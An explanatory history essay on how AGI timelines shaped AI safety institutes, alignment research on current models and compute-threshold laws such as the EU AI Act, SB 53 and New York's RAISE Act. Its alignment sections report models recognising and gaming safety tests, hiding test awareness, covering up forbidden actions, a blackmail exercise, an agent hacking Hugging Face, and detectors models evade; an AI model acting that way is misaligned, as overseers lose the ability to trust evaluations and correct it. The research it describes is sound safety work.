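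That month the Metaculus median for general AI reached its earliest date of the year. If governments had been following the forecasts, their interest in AGI risk should have been greatest then. Political change better explains what happened. Donald Trump had returned to the White House in January and revoked Biden's executive order, and Britain's Labour government, elected the previous July, had made growth its priority.

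India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 under the title "AI Impact". Its organizers focused on access to computing power, skills and uses of AI in poorer countries. The United States signed this time, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected any global governance of AI. By then the summits drew far more countries than the first had at Bletchley, and spent much less time on catastrophic risk. Bengio's international report on the science of AI safety, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, continued alongside the summits, and its second full edition appeared that month.

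### New names and remits

Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, officials said that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, while Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work "won't change". The government told Parliament that the team worked on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. As Kyle had said, the institute's testing of dangerous capabilities changed little. It also kept some research on social effects, including large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people, but dropped the founding plan's work on biased outputs.

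The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became the main government contact for companies that want their models tested. Its remit covers demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, and hidden flaws in foreign systems. It is also supposed to defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and doesn't license products. CAISI's 2025 remit relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

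In December 2025, the international network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits the group because its members now disagree about what AI safety means but can still compare test methods.

Britain's institute gained standing in 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on July 22, announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was breaking up the science and technology department and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. He also created an AI Taskforce close to his own office. It shares the short name of the 2023 body, but its job is to run the government's whole AI strategy. In September, Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's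 *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

In October, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, more than the original Taskforce's whole starting budget, and £100 million for a laboratory to work on AI and biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The newspaper connected the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Officials were reacting to what models had already done, not to the AI Futures Project's sharply shortened forecasts, which came out about two weeks later, on November 10.

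### Present harms and expected ones

Critics objected in 2023 that ministers were neglecting people AI was already harming. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, responded to the pause letter by calling the idea of existentially dangerous AI "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. It wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor. Before the Bletchley summit, experts cited in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* complained of too much focus on speculative catastrophe. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, noted that Hogarth's advisory board had a signals intelligence chief but no ethicist or civil society representative.

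Hogarth asked Harding for patience, since he had been in the job for 11 weeks, and promised more appointments. He replied more fully in his essay, arguing that present and future harms overlap, that both are urgent, and that an industry spending billions can afford to work on both. Hendrycks and Harris said much the same. Officials did not ignore the complaint, since they devoted one of the four groups of tests in the institute's founding plan to social harms.

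Whether one concern crowds out another depends on where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. Ministers had intended the Taskforce's £100 million for AI infrastructure and public services, so its turn toward safety took more resources from adoption than from work on discrimination or workers' rights. It is harder to tell where attention would have gone. The critics were right that extreme risks dominated the Bletchley summit, and bias later disappeared from the British institute's priorities. But that happened when the government moved toward security and growth, and the prime minister and technology secretary were talking less about extinction than their predecessors had, so fear of near-term AGI is a poor explanation for the decision.

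The case that the institutes were timely rests on how long they take to build. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* defends them with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, and is entrenched by the time they are clear. Testing is a way to learn about the effects sooner. The British institute published its first results in May 2024, 13 months after the Taskforce received its money. If ministers had waited for the security incidents of 2026 before hiring anyone, they would probably have had no comparable team of their own until well into 2027. Hogarth's expectation of fast progress justified starting early, and so did Sunak's more modest expectation of a stronger generation of models each year.

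Measuring a danger early is of limited use if nobody can act on the results. Sunak had complained that companies were "marking their own homework", but the institute that took over the job had no power to fail them. He argued that Parliament could not write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. Supporters of the voluntary approach add that companies share more with researchers who can't fine them, and may fix a flaw that a regulator would have had to prove in court. Repairing safeguards before a release is a real benefit, and it can happen without publicity.

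Both defenses have weakened over time. The institute has produced three years of the evidence that Sunak wanted to collect before legislating, and a company under pressure to release a model first has the most reason to shorten a voluntary test. In *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026), the journalist Ros Taylor asks whether the body is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow louder. Britain learns about the most advanced models through the institute's access to American companies, so ministers who try to make that access a legal duty risk losing some of the cooperation it depends on.

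## 2023 onward: alignment research on existing models

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the early work concerned hypothetical systems, because no existing program resembled the AGI that worried researchers. From 2023, while governments were hiring people to test AI models, alignment researchers at companies and nonprofits increasingly experimented on existing models, partly because they expected AGI soon.

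### From a deadline to a research agenda

If AGI may arrive within about three years, a ten-year research program will probably finish too late, so it becomes more valuable to develop methods that people can use soon. Developers would also have little time to invent a different kind of AI, so the first dangerous systems would probably resemble today's large language models with further training by reinforcement learning. In that training, developers reward a model for successful answers or actions. Findings from current models would therefore be more likely to apply to those systems. A short timeline gives researchers two reasons to experiment on current models that someone who expects AGI in 2060 would not have.

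Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, outlined a safety plan for short timelines in a January 2025 post, "What's the short timeline plan?" In his median scenario, AI would replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He imagined a company that would carry out any safety plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed the company by no more than three months. He assumed no breakthrough in alignment and no change in the basic design of models, so the plan had to rely on better versions of existing tools.

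Hobbhahn set two minimum goals for the company. It must prevent anyone from stealing the model, and it must make sure that the first AI able to greatly speed up alignment research isn't successfully scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while hiding them. He prioritized monitoring models' written reasoning and actions, learning how scheming develops, better tests and tighter security. He put fundamental research, including much of the work on what happens inside models, in a second tier. He wanted it to continue, but thought that working out the fundamentals first was too risky with two or three years left.

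That ranking is unusually direct evidence that a timeline changed someone's priorities. It was a quick sketch, and Hobbhahn asked others for something better. One commenter pointed out that he had assumed governments would not step in. A plan that relied on government action would include more work on demonstrations for officials and preparations for an emergency.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

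On July 5, 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. By superintelligence they meant AI much smarter than people, a higher bar than AGI, and they thought it could arrive "this decade". Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The deadline was a target rather than a forecast. Leike and Sutskever said they were very unsure how fast AI would develop, and chose to prepare for the harder case.

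The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. To do this, the team needed ways to train models on tasks too difficult for people to grade, and automated searches for bad behavior and its internal causes. The team would test the whole process on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

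OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold, the team's share would fall to 4 percent. According to six people familiar with the team, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* (Kahn, 2024), the team never received anything close to the promised amount, and managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said nobody had told the team whether it would get equal amounts each year or most of the total in the fourth. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence, but it lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

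Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned the remaining members. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the chip shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Neither account involves anyone at OpenAI deciding that superintelligence was further away. The team competed for chips inside a company with products to sell, and lost, so a public deadline is weak evidence of how an organization will spend its resources.

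Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by emphasizing rigorous testing of models under development. Their response moved the company further toward research on existing models. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described the company's approach as a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits meant to expose hidden problems.

### MIRI's turn to policy

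MIRI drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time. Its leaders had already lost faith in their main technical program and scaled it back. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later.

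Two developments in 2023 had influenced the decision. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected and made them more worried that little might separate existing AI from a catastrophic system. Politicians and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking each guest for their probability of an AI doomsday. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the two reasons as less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope of an agreement to stop.

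The researchers' timelines were short but not extreme. Most of them answered a poll in the fall of 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, a nine-year median would give an eight-year project a 54 percent chance of finishing before AGI, which is little reason to abandon long research. Their view of the research mattered more than their timelines. Bourgon wrote that most of the field was working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" of alignment, or was assuming those difficulties away.

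The announcement included a dissent from one staff member, who thought that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that regulators and company leaders needed technical arguments more than philosophical ones.

MIRI's move took little money out of alignment research. MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with a high in 2020 and a low in 2022, before the new strategy. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025 as it hired for communications and governance. The move matters more as an example of how short timelines affect people's choice of work. People who expect AGI soon will study current models only if they think alignment research can make useful progress in the time left. Those who don't think so are more likely to try to stop AI development.

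### Methods that fit a short deadline

Dangerous-capability evaluations, like those the British institute runs, suit a short deadline because nobody has to solve alignment first. A developer can test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and use the result to decide whether releasing it requires more than ordinary precautions. Testers can get results in weeks and give the same tasks to the next model.

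The weakness of studying existing models is that the next one may behave differently. Hobbhahn's group made its tests for scheming a second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). It still experiments on existing models, but now mainly to study how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, might produce scheming in future ones.

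Deliberately misaligned test models, or "model organisms", let researchers study a danger before it appears on its own. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Because the first group knew the goal, it could tell whether the others' methods had worked. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

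A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that monitors would catch the model if it misused one. Since the argument covers one model in one setting, the developer doesn't need a general theory of alignment and can combine several imperfect safeguards. But combining them helps only if they fail in different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if both miss the same ones. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to measure how much such errors overlap.

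Plans to automate alignment research reduce the work people must finish before AGI. People would need to make one AI system trustworthy enough to use as a researcher, and that system would do much of the rest. In Hobbhahn's scenario, such a system does a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, also emphasizes automated research in the essay series that includes *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025). But people would have to rely on the system's work before they had a reliable way to align the system. How dangerous this is depends on whether they can recognize good alignment research more easily than they can produce it.

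AI control also fits a short deadline, because it aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if the model is misaligned.

### An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0 percent. According to Nanda and colleagues, this was because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them, not because it had become perfectly aligned.

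Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to weaken the model's awareness that it was being tested. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The team used two contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations, called a steering vector, that corresponded to this awareness. When the team subtracted this vector from the activations during the tests, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8 percent.

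The true rate could be higher than 8 percent, because the intervention removed only some of the model's awareness that it was being tested, and more bad behavior may have stayed hidden. It could also be lower, because altering activations can have side effects that may have caused some of the bad behavior. Still, the result was immediately useful, because it showed Anthropic before release that it could not fully trust the original score. Researchers could do this work only because they had a model that recognized tests.

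### Two interpretability teams change their aims

The steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, yet it worked better than the sparse autoencoder, a tool on which researchers had spent far more effort. Sparse autoencoders came out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match an understandable concept, and some hoped eventually to reverse-engineer whole models.

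Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It improved their standard score, which measures how accurately they reproduce the original activations, but couldn't tell whether a better score made them more useful. The team then tested the prediction that detectors using the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It kept using sparse autoencoders to discover unexpected things inside models but stopped prioritizing them.

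During 2025 Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now starts from a problem that matters for AGI, chooses a measurable task on a current model as a proxy for it, and tries the simplest method first. It aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks. Others were working in a similar way, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda.

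The team reasoned partly from timelines. It thought AGI was likely enough within two to five years to place special value on work that would be useful by then. But Nanda and colleagues wrote that frequent feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on December 3 that the team had moved from trying to fully understand networks toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This timeframe refers to when the research would be useful and is not a forecast of AGI.

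Several of Lindsey's reasons concerned existing models. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needed people who could find out why. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which left less for monitors to read and made it more urgent to study the models' internal workings.

One way to inspect a model is to translate its activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text carries much of the original information, but the training doesn't explicitly reward truthful explanations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6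 before its release, the researchers found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defense.

### Better models or shorter timelines

Better models could explain much of this change, since even a researcher who expected AGI in 2050 would have found them worth studying. Nobody could investigate how a model recognizes that it is being tested until there was a model that could. In 2023 OpenAI said it was optimistic partly because many alignment problems could be studied on "today's models", and Nanda and colleagues wrote that recent models show safety-relevant behavior that earlier ones lacked.

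Forecasts reversed during 2025, when the Metaculus median moved later, and this provides a rough test of whether timelines were the main reason for seeking quick results. If they were, some teams should have become more patient, but Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers became less patient that year. They may not have shared the public forecasters' shift, so the test is inconclusive, but it supports their explanation, which relied heavily on better models and disappointing results.

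Companies also used this research for purposes unrelated to when AGI would arrive, such as investigating incidents and checking products. Some experiments were meant to persuade. For example, a member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point of an exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail was to have "something to describe to policymakers".

Better models made experiments possible, but they don't explain why OpenAI set a four-year deadline, why Hobbhahn ranked fundamental research lower, or why MIRI turned away from technical work. GPT-4 mattered to MIRI as evidence that time was short. Shorter timelines most clearly affected how soon people wanted results and their plans to hand the remaining research to AI.

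### The hard problem

Success in aligning current models may do nothing to solve the hardest part of the problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a version of a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. People can still check much of what today's models do, but they may not be able to check the work of a system much smarter than they are, and such a system might not let them correct a mistake.

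Researchers can neglect this problem without deciding to abandon it, because more tractable work produces results sooner. A student can publish a better detector within months, and a company can use it at once, while someone trying to understand models fully may have little to show for years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post criticizing Google DeepMind's approach, admits that it is hard to win support for the slower work when timelines are short, but still argues that researchers should understand the systems they are trying to monitor.

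Nanda and colleagues accept that measurable tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches models only when they explicitly say they are lying could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. The field's other measurements have problems too. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), by the safety research group FAR.AI, describes a July 2026 meeting of nearly 200 people where speakers discussed detectors that models learn to evade and benchmarks on which models have surpassed the expert graders.

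Defenders of work on current models can reply that a field can prepare for several dates at once, even if one person can't. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each timeline's leverage as well as its probability. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and sees a 70 percent chance that AGI comes soon. Suppose also that success matters equally either way, and that results grow with the square root of the number of people on each kind of work, so each extra person adds less. The best division is then about 84 people on work that produces results soon and 16 on slower work, which nobody would do if all 100 planned for the likelier date.

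Google DeepMind's researchers call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and argue only that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Interpretability also grew from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds by 2025, so more people could be working on ambitious projects even if those projects' share of the field shrank.

Some of that slower work continues outside the two teams. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters, without using sparse autoencoders to untangle them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisits an older image-recognition network in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer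 were easy to interpret. If the hypothesis holds, the two teams turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming more practical. Funders also still support slower work and have made a grant to Resolution for rigorous alignment research.

Unfinished theoretical research could be useful even if AGI comes soon. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could direct a future AI to continue an incomplete research agenda, and would then depend less on the AI's own judgment about what to study. People would first have to start those agendas, and they would need to know the subject well enough to evaluate the AI's work. If the field trains nearly everyone on quick experiments with current models, it may have too few people who can do this.

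## 2023 onward: laws written for models not yet built

Legislators had to work further ahead than alignment researchers, who could start experimenting on a new model within days. A law can take years to write and apply, and by then companies will be selling models whose abilities the drafters had no way to observe. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first capable AI agents all appeared in between.

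European and American legislators settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model, to determine which models their laws cover. A developer can estimate this number before the model exists. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or rule applies to a model.

### Estimating training compute

Testing a model's abilities requires a finished model. Training compute is easier to know early, because a developer has to reserve chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give another reason for using it, which is that it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts this approximation:

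C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

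For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This total is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's strictest model rules begin, and below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers chose. The Commission allows an error of 30 percent, which would not put the model on the other side of either threshold. A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Using the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, 16,000 of these chips would need about 53 days to train this model.

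Setting a compute threshold above all existing models delays a law's effect without naming a start date. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Hogarth expected, the largest models go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 months. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covered the best model of 2023, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ applied only to its successors.

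The table compares the EU's law with a US executive order, two California bills and a New York law.

| Measure | What triggers it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest model rules | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
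| US executive order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutdown, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 1, 2026 |
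| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. France, Germany and Italy objected that year and wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. The negotiators planned for abilities that models did not yet have, though they did not say when dangerous models would arrive. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs) mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

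The lightest duties apply to providers of every general-purpose model, who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. It makes exceptions for narrow systems, such as one that only transcribes speech.

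Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP face stricter rules, as models with "systemic risk". Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training starts. They then have to assess and reduce large-scale risks. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. A provider can seek an exemption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

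The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will mainly check that signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show that their own measures satisfy the law, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta declined to sign.

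In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told a budget conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this in 2026. Six months later the Commission proposed to delay part of the AI Act. The resulting amendments, the Digital Omnibus, moved the rules for certain high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Officials justified the changes as a way to simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time.

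The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to worries about AGI. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

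The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### The American executive order

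President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was the first of these measures to take effect. Developers planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model from theft and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model. The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological data because of concern that a much smaller specialized model could help someone design a pathogen.

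When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations in training, so he was asking for information about systems that did not yet exist. The order contained no forecast. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said in March 2025, after leaving office, that systems fitting the term AGI would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency, but his statement doesn't show what officials believed in 2023.

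Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting rule after less than 15 months. Three days later he signed another order directing agencies to remove barriers to AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In February xAI released Grok 3, which by outside estimates was among the first models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill went much further than the executive order. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year,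 and the state attorney general could have sued violators.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 argued about how soon such harm was plausible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, got some of them, and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it and called the existential risk behind it an illusion. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, also opposed it, complaining that Wiener was focusing on hypothetical dangers and neglecting demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

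Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and asked a group of experts to advise him.

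A month later, Anthropic urged governments to act within 18 months, saying that time to prevent risks was quickly running out. California and New York both enacted much milder laws by that deadline, the end of April 2026.

### Company promises become legal duties

Lawmakers modeled those laws on policies that AI companies had already written for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These policies rely on if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, the company will apply particular safeguards before going further. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it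 released the model with stronger protection against theft and misuse.

Like the promises companies made in Seoul, if-then commitments don't require people to agree on when an ability will appear, and a company pays for the safeguards only once it does. But a company can rewrite a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

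Newsom's experts published their final report in June 2025. It emphasized transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The finished law omits the "kill switch" and outside audits, two of the more restrictive ideas in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

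The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the requirement to implement the framework makes them binding, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to follow them. It must also update the framework every year and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

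A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a safety framework with risk levels defined in advance, but the EU's AI Office can judge whether the framework is good enough.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that advances in AI would not wait for agreement in Washington. Newsom signed it that month and called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Public forecasts of AGI were moving later at the time. The bill succeeded less because of any change in timelines than because removing the audits and the ban on risky releases had made it easier to accept.

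New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Andrew Gounardes, its state senate sponsor, warned that the time left to set up guardrails was shrinking because the technology was developing so fast. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, as in SB 1047, and barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the law close to California's. They replaced the cost test with a revenue test of $500 million, reduced the penalties and created an oversight office in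 the Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

### Thresholds that age

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As developers spend more, models that are no longer exceptional cross it. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, roughly the recent rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 10²⁵ about 25 months later. A developer could then match a regulated model while staying well below the American threshold.

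Thresholds set in dollars also become outdated as computing gets cheaper. Under the Commission's assumptions about speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours on H100s. At $2 an hour, that costs $112 million, just enough for SB 1047 to have applied. At $1 an hour, the same run would have cost $56 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

European legislators anticipated some of this. In a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they called 10²⁵ an "initial" threshold and said it should be adjusted as algorithms and chips improved. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model below the threshold that is equally capable. As of July 27, 2026, the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10²⁵. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions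 every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Size and danger

Newsom's complaint that a small model can be dangerous holds regardless of how much time passes. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before answering, which adds nothing to its training compute. A developer can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's compute total need not include the compute that went into the large one, so the small model could be very capable and remain below 10²⁵.

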